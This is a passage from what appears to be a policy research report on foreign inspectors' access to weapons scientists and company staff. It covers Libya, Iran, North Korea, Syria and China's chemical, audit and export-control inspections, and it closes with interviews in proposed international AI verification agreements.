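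Libya approached Britain in March 2003, just as the United States was about to invade Iraq. That October, German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, which made further denial difficult. American sanctions were still hurting Libya's oil industry, and only Washington could lift them. Libya was therefore under pressure, in the sense that the other side controlled something it would lose by refusing. But no resolution ordered it to open its nuclear programme, and it could have kept quiet and lived with the sanctions, as it had for years, so the arrangement looks more like a voluntary exchange than a forced concession.

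In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. Whether or not that is true, any government considering the same bargain now has to weigh how long the reward will last.

### The gap in the nuclear rules

Both countries had to volunteer access to their scientists because the nuclear rules give inspectors no general right to it. The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's members drafted in the early 1970s, lets inspectors examine records, measure and sample nuclear material, and use cameras and seals. If that is not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection, with access to additional "information or locations", but the agreement does not mention access to people.

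A state that accepts the Additional Protocol of 1997 must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about its uranium mines, nuclear research and centrifuge manufacturing, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. But the model text, like the American version, does not list interviews among the things inspectors may do, so the omission is not a special concession to the United States as a nuclear-armed state. In a state without nuclear weapons, inspectors could swab a centrifuge workshop for traces of uranium and ask the government what the workshop had made, but they could not insist on speaking to the people who worked there.

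The lack of interview rights in the protocol is more informative than their absence from the missile treaties. Governments negotiated the protocol between 1993 and 1997, when the agency was interviewing weapons scientists in Iraq and had just done so in South Africa, so they had recent evidence that interviews worked. They were also writing rules that countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, would have to follow. Chemical inspectors got a limited right to interview people in the same decade, which the negotiators could have copied. This doesn't prove that anyone proposed a similar right for nuclear inspectors and was refused, but it is unlikely that the negotiators left it out because they were unaware of the option.

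Many states let inspectors talk to staff as a courtesy, and a refusal may look suspicious. But if a government refuses, the agency has to argue that the state should do more than it promised.

### Iran and the missing professor

On 4 February 2006, the IAEA's board told Iran to take several steps to restore confidence, after three years of investigating nuclear work that Iran had hidden for nearly two decades. One step was to allow "access to individuals", documents, equipment and certain military workshops, according to *Requests Iran to extend full and prompt cooperation to the Agency* (2006), a copy of the resolution posted online by the German peace-research group AG Friedensforschung. The board acknowledged that such measures "extend beyond the formal requirements of the Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol".

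The resolution also described confidence-building measures as necessary but voluntary and not legally binding. Twenty-seven of the 35 members voted for it, including China and Russia. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Libya and South Africa, which had both allowed such access, abstained.

The agency particularly wanted to interview two former heads of the Physics Research Centre, an institute that had advised Iran's defence ministry and tried to buy equipment that could be used for enrichment. In February 2006 it met one of them, who had been a professor at a technical university while running the centre. He said he had used his expertise, his connections and his office at the centre to buy equipment for the university. Inspectors took samples from some of the equipment, which gave them a way to test his account.

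Iran would not let inspectors interview the other man. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), Iran also declined to discuss several questions about enrichment because it considered them outside its safeguards agreement. The board's wording supported Iran's legal argument, at least on interviews. The day after the board's vote, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but not ratified.

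The Security Council then tried to make the request binding. In March 2006 its president called on Iran to take the steps the board had listed. In December, Resolution 1737 imposed sanctions and required Iran to give the agency whatever access and cooperation it requested to verify a halt to enrichment and settle outstanding questions. The next resolution, in March 2007, required states to freeze the assets of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head whom the agency had been unable to meet. His entry on the sanctions list mentioned Iran's refusal to let the agency interview him.

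That is an unusual penalty, because it published the scientist's name and punished him for a decision that his government may have made. In June 2008 the foreign secretary complained in his preface to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2008) that the agency still lacked the access to individuals it required. Two years later, the Council finally included people explicitly in Resolution 1929, which required Iran to provide access without delay to all the "sites, equipment, persons and documents" the agency requested. China and Russia also voted for the resolution.

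Iran's formal obligations were now much like Iraq's in the 1990s, though they included nothing like the detailed terms on private interviews in Resolution 1441. Iran still did not let inspectors interview Fakhrizadeh. Four years of orders and sanctions had expanded the inspectors' rights without improving their access. Iraq had been different because inspectors were already in the country under the terms of a ceasefire, and its rulers remembered a recent war.

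Iran could also give a better reason than Iraq had for hiding its scientists. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranians connected with nuclear work, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of exposing scientists to their killers. A remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, in an attack that Iran blamed on Israel, and Israel killed at least ten more nuclear scientists in its air strikes of June 2025. These deaths do not show that inspectors leaked anything, since Israel had its own sources and the Security Council had published Fakhrizadeh's name. But a government asked for a list of its nuclear specialists, and the specialists themselves, would have to consider that some of them might be killed within a few years.

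### What Iran accepted when it could bargain

The nuclear deal of July 2015 dropped the Council's demand for access to persons, and its published text gave inspectors no right to name an engineer and question him. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, to accept limits on enrichment, and to follow a procedure for disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not agree on access, a joint commission could advise on a solution, and the whole process was to take no more than 24 days.

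Iran dealt with its past weapons work under a separate roadmap, by answering the International Atomic Energy Agency's questions in writing and at technical meetings. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and had done some related work afterwards. The agency's board then closed the matter, although the agency had never interviewed the man it believed had led the effort. In January 2016 the UN Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed, including the clause requiring access to persons.

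The six governments negotiating with Iran (the United States, China, Russia and three European powers) cared most about how quickly it could make enough uranium for a bomb, which inspectors could check by counting centrifuges and weighing material. Iran was under heavy sanctions and negotiated from a weaker position, but it had something the other side wanted and could walk away. Under those conditions, the six governments gave up a right that they had together ordered Iran to grant five years earlier. This fits the bargaining-power explanation well.

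The deal began to break down when the United States left it in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol again in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on a process for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it after the agency's board passed a resolution critical of Iran in November, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution.

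Meanwhile, France, Germany and Britain had used a clause of the deal to bring back the old sanctions. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Council's resolutions of 2006 to 2010 have applied again since 28 September 2025. On that view, Iran must again give the agency access to persons. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force.

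The agency's board has not pressed Iran for access to its scientists. Its November 2025 resolution and the one in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the board passed in June by 21 votes to 3, demand information about nuclear material and access to verify it, but neither mentions individuals. This is understandable, because the inspectors would rather see Iran's enriched uranium than question people about it. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and the inspectors have not seen it since.

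Iran now refuses even to discuss monitoring while it is under threat. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a letter quoted in the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), Iran blamed "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, but said it was committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

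Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November and insisted that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. In the previous quarter, inspectors had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian programme. Iran complained to the agency and stressed that inspectors' information must stay confidential. The reward is an attempt to get defectors to reveal what the government will not let its scientists say in interviews. It may also make interviews harder to arrange, because an Iranian engineer seen talking alone to a foreigner now has to worry that his superiors will think he is selling secrets.

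Iran has faced more force than Libya did over its weapons programme and has given inspectors far less access. The attackers damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they neither occupied the country nor obtained a ceasefire that required it to admit inspectors. Unless military pressure ends in terms the attackers can enforce, it may simply give a government another reason to keep its experts away from inspectors.

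### North Korea offers interviews but refuses samples

The Security Council made the same demand of North Korea sooner than it did of Iran. On 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, Resolution 1718 required it to give the IAEA "such access to individuals, documentation, equipments and facilities" as the agency considered necessary. The wording closely follows the board's request to Iran eight months earlier, which also acknowledged that these measures went beyond the safeguards agreement. The board had asked Iran for a voluntary step, but the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and could make its demand binding.

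North Korea's ambassador rejected the resolution in the Council chamber and walked out, and no interviews with the country's weapons scientists followed. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, had no IAEA inspectors on its territory, and had just set off a nuclear explosion. China, its main trading partner, had voted for the resolution but did not want sanctions severe enough to bring down the North Korean government.

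Negotiation seemed to achieve more. At the Six-Party Talks, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States offered North Korea fuel and political concessions in return for dismantling its nuclear programme. The *Press Communique of the Heads of Delegation Meeting of the Sixth Round* (2008), issued after a meeting in Beijing that ended on 12 July, listed three ways to verify the North's disarmament: visits to facilities, review of documents and "interviews with technical personnel", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*.

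North Korea's agreement with the other five countries to allow interviews in its nuclear programme looks like a real concession, and no other state that had tested a nuclear weapon has made one like it. But the text was weaker than Resolution 1718. It did not specify who would choose the interviewees or whether officials could attend. Experts from the six countries would do the checking, with the IAEA in a minor role, so North Korea would have been helping to run its own inspection. Any further measures required the agreement of all six, which gave North Korea a veto.

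A dispute over these further measures soon stopped the process. The United States wanted inspectors to take samples of soil and nuclear waste, which can reveal how much plutonium a reactor has produced. North Korea first wanted to be removed from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and in August it stopped disabling its reactor complex at Yongbyon. It also sought something like reciprocity, arguing that inspectors should check South Korea for American nuclear weapons.

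American negotiators went to Pyongyang at the start of October, and the State Department announced the results on 11 October in *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008). The document repeated the July terms on interviews and said that North Korea had also accepted sampling. The United States took North Korea off the terrorism list the same day. A month later, North Korea's foreign ministry denied having agreed to sampling and said that verification would consist only of site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians.

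North Korea thus refused sampling but still accepted interviews. It had recent reason to fear sampling, because American analysts had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on some of the 18,000 pages of Yongbyon records it had handed over that May, although it denied having an enrichment programme. Interviews with its technicians were less of a threat, because the government, one of the world's most repressive, could choose who spoke, rehearse their answers and punish their families. A state with that much control over its people risks little by agreeing to interviews, so its agreement is of very little use to inspectors unless they can pick the interviewees and check what they say.

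The talks broke down in December 2008 over how to put the rules in writing. In April 2009 North Korea left them, expelled the remaining inspectors and restarted its nuclear facilities, and in May it carried out a second nuclear test. The promised interviews never took place. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new hall of centrifuges, and its engineers answered some of his questions. Hecker learned a good deal, but as a guest he saw only what his hosts chose to show him.

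### Syria under two governments

Syria promised access to its chemical weapons scientists in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. That August a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to strike. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States in Geneva that Syria should give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) describes the decision as taken under American and Russian pressure.

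The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) made the arrangement binding on 27 September. Syria had to allow "immediate and unfettered access to individuals" whom the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, had grounds to think important for its work. This access was much wider than the convention's own right to interview staff at a facility, since it also covered people who had retired or worked elsewhere. The resolution did not expressly provide for private interviews or require a list of names. After the vote, according to the UN Security Council (2013), Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the resolution fully matched the Russian-American agreement and that inspectors would respect Syria's sovereignty.

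Within weeks, the United States and Russia had agreed on a kind of access to another country's scientists that neither had ever given the other. Both could expect to gain from the agreement, since the United States avoided a military operation that Congress might have refused to support and Russia kept its ally in power.

Bashar al-Assad's government gave up a large declared chemical stockpile, which other countries destroyed, and let inspectors interview some of the people involved in the programme. But its account kept changing, and of the 26 questions the OPCW raised about the declaration over the following years, only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The inspectors' right to "unfettered" access was of limited use because the government could decide who entered the country. It later refused a visa to one of the team's leading experts and kept out the OPCW investigators whose job was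 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In February 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, received the OPCW's director-general in Damascus, along with a member of the investigation team that Assad had barred. The new government recognised its obligations and promised to cooperate. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites the next month, and their interviews with former chemical weapons experts supported the view that Assad had not declared the whole programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

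The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Assad had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but inspectors had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 they had visited over 20 sites, taken 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former experts. The interviews, samples and documents together suggested that at least four of the sites should have been in Syria's declaration. That month, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the north and centre of the country.

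Syria has also given the OPCW lists of witnesses it had requested and documents covering the roles of staff at research centres and who gave orders to use the weapons, according to Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*. Jeles was writing for the Syrian state news agency, which has an interest in praising the government's openness, but the OPCW has confirmed the interviews and earlier deliveries of documents. Its director-general also reported in November 2026 that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

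Cooperation has had setbacks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the OPCW had to suspend its work in Syria and postpone interviews about alleged attacks because of security threats. These problems look more like signs of a weak state than of a deceitful one, though outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference.

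Syria's new government has an unusually strong reason to be candid, because the weapons programme's secrets incriminate its enemies. It also wants to recover the voting rights that the convention's members took away from Syria in 2021. In November 2025 the members agreed to let the OPCW's executive council decide when to restore them. Syria's openness is not purely voluntary, because Resolution 2118 still binds it. But the same resolution bound Assad for eleven years and he gave much less, so inspectors have gained more from the change in what the government has to hide than from their binding right.

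The scientists' interests differ from the state's. Al-Bab (2026) reported that Syria had arrested 18 chemical weapons suspects by May 2026. In July the government announced the arrest of a former officer whom it accused of running sarin depots and production, according to CNA's *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons* (2026). By September it was preparing the first court hearing for people linked to the programme. Victims have a strong claim to see such people tried, but every arrest gives other chemists reason to fear that an honest interview with inspectors could lead to their own arrest.

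The OPCW keeps evidence for a UN body that helps to prosecute crimes in Syria. It says it protects information identifying witnesses in line with their consent, which should reassure a nurse who treated victims more than a chemist who made sarin. Such a chemist would have been more willing to talk if given the kind of protection for past weapons work that existed in occupied Germany. Syria could hardly offer the same protection in full, because its weapons killed Syrian civilians. It could still offer some protection to people who designed or stored the weapons, in return for a full account, while excluding those who ordered or carried out attacks.

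For each of the five states, the table shows the pressure it faced, the access to people that it promised or others demanded, and what inspectors obtained.

| State | Pressure applied | Access promised or demanded | Access given |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Little by 1993: most American sanctions had ended | Anywhere, any time, within reason | Staff of the enrichment and bomb programmes |
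| Libya, from 2003 | American sanctions, the example of Iraq, an intercepted shipment | Full transparency, beyond both nuclear agreements | Scientists and officials, with suppliers abroad filling a gap |
| Iran, 2006 to 2026 | Sanctions and Council orders, then air strikes | The Council demanded access to "persons" in 2010; the 2015 deal dropped it | One former research head in 2006, but not the other; no bombed sites since June 2025 |
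| North Korea, 2006 to 2009 | Sanctions and a Council order, then aid and concessions | The Council demanded access to individuals; North Korea agreed to interviews with technical personnel | No interviews under either text |
| Syria under Assad, 2013 to 2024 | Threat of air strikes and a Council order | "Immediate and unfettered access to individuals" | Some interviews, but an incomplete account and barred investigators |
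| Syria since December 2024 | The same order, and suspended voting rights | Cooperation with all the OPCW's work | Several rounds of interviews with former experts, and witness lists |

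## Foreign questioning that China already permits, 2004 to 2026

China can veto any Security Council order to admit foreign questioners, but it still lets foreign officials question people on its territory every year. International inspectors visit its chemical plants, American regulators interview the accountants who audit its companies, and American export officials visit factories that have bought sensitive equipment. They mostly question company staff rather than weapons scientists, but the terms of this access show what China will accept when it is largely free to refuse.

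### Seven hundred chemical inspections

China says it has received more inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other member. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025, as quoted in China Daily, gives a total of 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. Many of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China during the Second World War. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 by March 2025.

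The total reflects the size of China's chemical industry more than any special openness. Countries with more plants to declare get more visits, and China pointed out in a July 2025 statement that its chemical industry is the world's largest (OPCW, 2025).

Inspectors at a Chinese plant have the same right as elsewhere to interview any employee with a government representative present. It is hard to know how often they use this right because the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says a standing meeting of 17 government bodies coordinates the reception of inspectors, with further offices in the provinces. The convention gives the host five days' notice of inspections at the least sensitive plants, which is enough time to choose which employees will be on shift.

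China gained from joining, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the weapons it abandoned in China and restricts members' trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. But every member accepts the same inspections, so the arrangement is reciprocal between peers.

### How an audit file became a state secret

The audit dispute is more informative, because China refused access for over a decade and then granted it. Companies that sell shares in the United States must have an accounting firm check their books, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects those firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. China would not let the PCAOB work freely on its territory, partly because an auditor's notes might contain state secrets. A commentator in the South China Morning Post's *What are the US audit regulator’s inspectors doing in Hong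 Kong?* gave the location of an oilfield and data on food reserves as examples.

*柳暗花明* (薛, 吴 and colleagues, 2022), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, traces the negotiations over audit inspections. In 2012 China let American officials watch its regulators inspect a big accounting firm, and in 2013 it agreed to hand over some audit papers that contained no state secrets. But the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, wanted to inspect firms in China itself, alone or jointly, while China wanted it to rely entirely on Chinese inspections. Article 177 of China's Securities Law also forbids foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly on Chinese territory.

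In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred companies from trading on American markets if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a government was obstructing inspections of their auditors. The board first made this finding about China in 2021. By August 2022 American regulators had named 159 of the roughly 200 Chinese companies with American listings as at risk of delisting.

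China signed an agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that day, the board may choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine without consulting Chinese authorities. It may see complete audit papers and keep what it needs, and it has "direct access to interview and take testimony from all personnel" associated with those audits.

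The Chinese account differs on the interviews. As 薛 and colleagues summarise it, American inspectors must get documents through the Chinese regulator and question staff with Chinese participation and assistance. Jones Day's *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials* (2022) notes the same emphasis. The two accounts are compatible if "direct" means that the Americans ask the questions themselves with a Chinese official in the room, and each government could then tell its public that it had won the point it cared about.

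### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The Americans chose the witnesses. On 22 August, four days before the signing, the board's staff gave the China Securities Regulatory Commission a list of people they wanted to testify in October and November. The commission arranged for them to appear, and the staff finished on schedule on 11 November, according to the PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022).

More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, inspecting the mainland affiliate of KPMG and the Hong Kong firm of PwC. They reviewed eight audits, deliberately including types of company whose files China had previously withheld, such as large state-owned enterprises. The Peninsula reported that one of the companies was China Southern Airlines and that Chinese regulators were expected to attend interviews and testimony. The board got every interview it asked for. The South China Morning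 Post reported that this was the first time China had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

The board had promised Congress complete access, so it had an interest in saying it got it. But its findings make the claim more believable. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC ones, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Inspections Find Deficiencies in China and Hong Kong Audits*. The results would probably have been better if the firms or the government had carefully cleaned the files beforehand. It is less clear how much the interviews contributed, because inspectors can find most auditing mistakes from documents alone.

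The agreement let inspectors pick people by name and insist on seeing them, and in that respect it resembles Resolution 1441 more than START. But the inspections covered only audits, so an accountant who had seen something odd at a defence contractor had no duty to discuss it unless it affected the accounts.

### Reciprocity on paper, pressure in practice

Chinese regulators stressed that the agreement was fully reciprocal, because each side may inspect accounting firms in the other's territory. Hardly any American companies sell shares on mainland Chinese exchanges, so China has little reason to use this right, and the United States gave up very little by offering it.

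China's agreement is better described as the result of mild economic coercion. Before China agreed, the United States could already threaten to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges, and the PCAOB openly credits that threat for its access. The timing also suggests coercion, because China had offered only supervised and partial arrangements for ten years and let the Americans choose the firms and witnesses only when most of its American-listed companies were on a list for removal.

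This differed from the coercion of Iraq because the law applies to every country and China could have let its companies leave the New York exchanges. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, did announce that they would give up their listings there. They gave commercial reasons, but their departure also reduced the number of sensitive audits that American inspectors could ask for in later years, so China could open its online retailers' accounts without exposing the later accounts of some of its oil companies.

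The agreement therefore belongs with the mixed cases, like Libya's disarmament, and is weak evidence of what peer states grant each other freely. It is better evidence that a powerful state will let foreigners question named people if refusing would do it enough harm and it can tolerate the subject of the questions.

The board has kept its access. According to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, by the end of 2023 it had inspected firms whose clients made up 99 per cent of the market value of American-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors. The threat of a trading ban also remains. Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the board can make a new finding of obstruction at any time.

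American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate committee that new members of the audit board would examine whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. Neither report gives an example of a blocked interview.

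In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) treats the visit as part of an effort to preserve the agreement. The move from Hong Kong to Shanghai matters because the mainland has much stricter rules on foreign questioning.

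### Checking on the buyers of American equipment

American officials have been visiting Chinese factories for longer than Chinese auditors. Some American goods, such as powerful computers and chipmaking machines, have both civilian and military uses, so exporters need a licence to send them to China. To find out whether buyers are using these goods as promised, the US Commerce Department carries out end-use checks, in which its staff visit the company to verify where an item is and what it is used for, according to a report by Congress's audit office (GAO, 2004).

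The checks in China began after President Bill Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. The US Commerce Department announced the hundredth in about 2000 and said that most had concerned high-performance computers. China's trade ministry helped to arrange some of them, but not all. In June 2002 the US Commerce Department (2002) published its first list of foreign companies it had been unable to check, and nine of the eleven were Chinese.

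The two governments settled the dispute in April 2004, when a Chinese vice-minister of commerce and an American under-secretary exchanged letters on procedures for the visits. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, described the understanding as resolving "a long-standing issue". The text, including any terms on interviews, is classified. In practice, Chinese commerce ministry officials normally schedule the visits and attend them.

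An end-use check allows only limited questioning. If Norhaven were in China and had bought an American etching machine, an American official could ask to see the machine and its records. He might well meet Ilse Varga and ask her what the machine makes, but he would have no obvious basis for asking where she had been for seven months unless the machine had gone with her.

These visits have already included chip factories. In 2007 the United States started a programme that let selected Chinese companies receive controlled goods without individual licences if they agreed to reviews of their records and visits by American officials. The visits were meant to be more thorough than ordinary checks. Three of the companies could receive chipmaking equipment, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008).

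The companies' consent was not enough, because a foreign inspector in China also needs the state's consent. China's government had not agreed to visits under the new programme, so the Commerce Department planned to rely on the 2004 understanding. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments had a suitable agreement. The department disagreed and insisted that the understanding covered all export-control inspections there.

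Visits stalled again during the pandemic. In February 2022 the Commerce Department put 33 Chinese companies on its Unverified List because it could not complete checks on them. That October it set deadlines, described in the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Unverified and Unsure* (2024). A company can go on the Unverified List if officials cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it. If the check is still incomplete after another 60 days, the department begins moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American goods almost completely.

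The Chinese ministry then became more cooperative. In August 2023 the department removed 33 companies from the list after China and five other governments helped it complete checks. Since then, it has added some Chinese companies to the list and removed others after successful visits. The Institute for Financial Integrity, which trains companies to comply with such rules, credits the list with helping officials complete visits in China.

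That is plausible, but China also dropped its strict pandemic travel rules around the end of 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway. Diplomacy may have helped too, since the removals in August 2023 came days before the American commerce secretary flew to Beijing. The deadlines probably mattered because they made delay hurt the Chinese buyer instead of the American exporter, and the buyer could then complain to its own ministry.

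The 2004 understanding covers American visits to Chinese buyers and shows no sign of reciprocity. China accepts the visits because its companies want the goods. This arrangement is also the easiest to avoid, since a company that buys no American equipment does not have to receive American inspectors.

### Depositions and data

China restricts foreign private lawyers much more tightly than foreign government inspectors. In American civil cases, lawyers often question witnesses under oath before trial, in a session called a deposition. China does not allow foreign lawyers to take depositions on its territory, even from willing witnesses. According to the US State Department's *China Judicial Assistance Information*, anyone who takes part risks arrest, detention or deportation.

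A foreign court seeking evidence in China must send its request to the Ministry of Justice under the Hague Evidence Convention. China opted out of the articles that would let foreign consuls question Chinese citizens or let a foreign court appoint its own commissioner to do so, according to HCCH's *China*. Harris Sliwoski's *Taking Depositions in China* explains that China regards an oath administered by a foreigner as a violation of its judicial sovereignty, even if the session is held in a hotel room.

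Hong Kong, however, has its own legal system and permits voluntary depositions whatever the witness's nationality. JD Supra's *How to Schedule Chinese Depositions* therefore advises American lawyers to bring willing witnesses there. The first audit interviews also took place in Hong Kong, probably because China could allow them there without immediately setting a precedent for the mainland.

China's data laws follow the same principle as its rules on witnesses. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. The law defines data as recorded information, so it may not cover what an engineer remembers, but it would cover the logbook she needs to refresh her memory. The Securities Law has a similar rule for documents about the securities business.

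These rules allow foreigners to get answers, but only through a Chinese authority, which can approve the request, alter it or leave it unanswered. Louis Henkin preferred a similar arrangement for the United States, but an American company or engineer can challenge the government before an independent judge.

### The mission to Wuhan

In early 2021 China admitted foreign scientists to investigate a subject that embarrassed it, the origins of Covid-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent 17 international experts to Wuhan, where doctors had identified the first cases, for a joint study with 17 Chinese colleagues. The international experts stayed for four weeks, including two weeks in quarantine. The WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent, so it had negotiated the terms of the joint study with China the year before.

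The team talked to doctors, market officials, an early patient and scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose research on bat coronaviruses had led to suspicions of a laboratory leak. But the visit to the institute lasted only a few hours and was meant as a scientific discussion, not an audit. The hosts arranged the meetings, and the Chinese half of the team had to agree to the joint report.

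The experts also could not check much of what they heard. They asked for the raw data on 174 early patients and received summaries. In March the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it.

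China's behaviour is consistent both with hiding a leak and with resenting an accusation it believed to be false. Either way, a peer under suspicion refused to subject its scientists to the kind of scrutiny that inspectors had applied to Iraq's, as the bargaining-power explanation predicts. Other governments had little to threaten it with. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the following month China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of dumping.

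### When China says yes

| Question | Chemical plants | Audit firms | Buyers of American goods | Wuhan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom? | Any employee of the plant: fairly wide | Anyone who worked on the chosen audits: wide | Usually company representatives: narrow | People the hosts made available: narrow |
| About what? | Facts the inspection needs: narrow | The audit: narrow | The item and its use: narrow | The origins of the virus: wide on paper |
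| Where? | In effect, at the plant: narrow | Hong Kong, then also the mainland: fairly wide | The buyer's premises: narrow | Sites agreed with the hosts: narrow |
| With whom present? | Government representatives: narrow | Chinese regulators take part: narrow | Normally ministry officials: narrow | Chinese colleagues: narrow |
| What follows a refusal? | A note in the report: narrow | Possible delisting: severe | Possible loss of American supplies: severe | Nothing specified: narrow |

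In the arrangements that have worked, a Chinese authority organises the visit and may have someone in the room. The questions concern commercial matters that the inspectors can check against other evidence, such as a production log, an audit file or a machine on the factory floor. The employer usually wants the visit to go well because its business depends on passing. Refusal also has consequences, though for chemical inspections the consequence is mostly embarrassment at breaking a rule that nearly every other country follows.

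The Wuhan mission had official participation but met almost none of the other conditions. The early audit talks are even more useful for separating these conditions, because the subject and the firms hardly changed between 2012 and 2022. China had always been willing to have its own officials involved, but by 2022 its companies could lose their American listings if it refused inspections. An official presence therefore looks like a minimum condition for China, and American inspectors needed a credible penalty to get the right to choose the witnesses.

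## Whether the United States and China could accept access to each other's chip specialists

When American audit inspectors questioned Chinese accountants in 2022, they learned about company accounts but nothing that would help the United States make better products. Questioning a lithography engineer would be more sensitive. An inspector might learn whether her country is cheating, but might also take home some of the technical knowledge the two countries are competing over. American export controls exist partly to keep such knowledge out of China, and China is spending heavily to acquire it.

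### What the AI treaty proposals ask of people

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Interviews are among those that work only if the inspected country lets inspectors in. Inspectors would conduct them at AI companies, where they would also check documents and code. At chip factories, inspectors would mainly establish how many chips a plant makes and whether the chips meet agreed rules.

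Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors regularly talk with employees face to face, because a determined government could block every other way for a whistleblower to reach them. That is a good reason to make interviews routine. If inspectors talk to everyone on a team once a year, no engineer has to explain to her superiors why inspectors asked to see her.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more specific about the setting, and recommends neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. It describes consent by countries, which agree to let inspectors interview their personnel.

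Baker and colleagues count interviews as one of six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. They admit that it is unclear how well interviews work, because people may be able to lie without the interviewer noticing. The layers that rely on people also seem less independent than Baker and colleagues claim. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on much the same people, those who know the secret, so a government that picks a small, loyal team weakens both.

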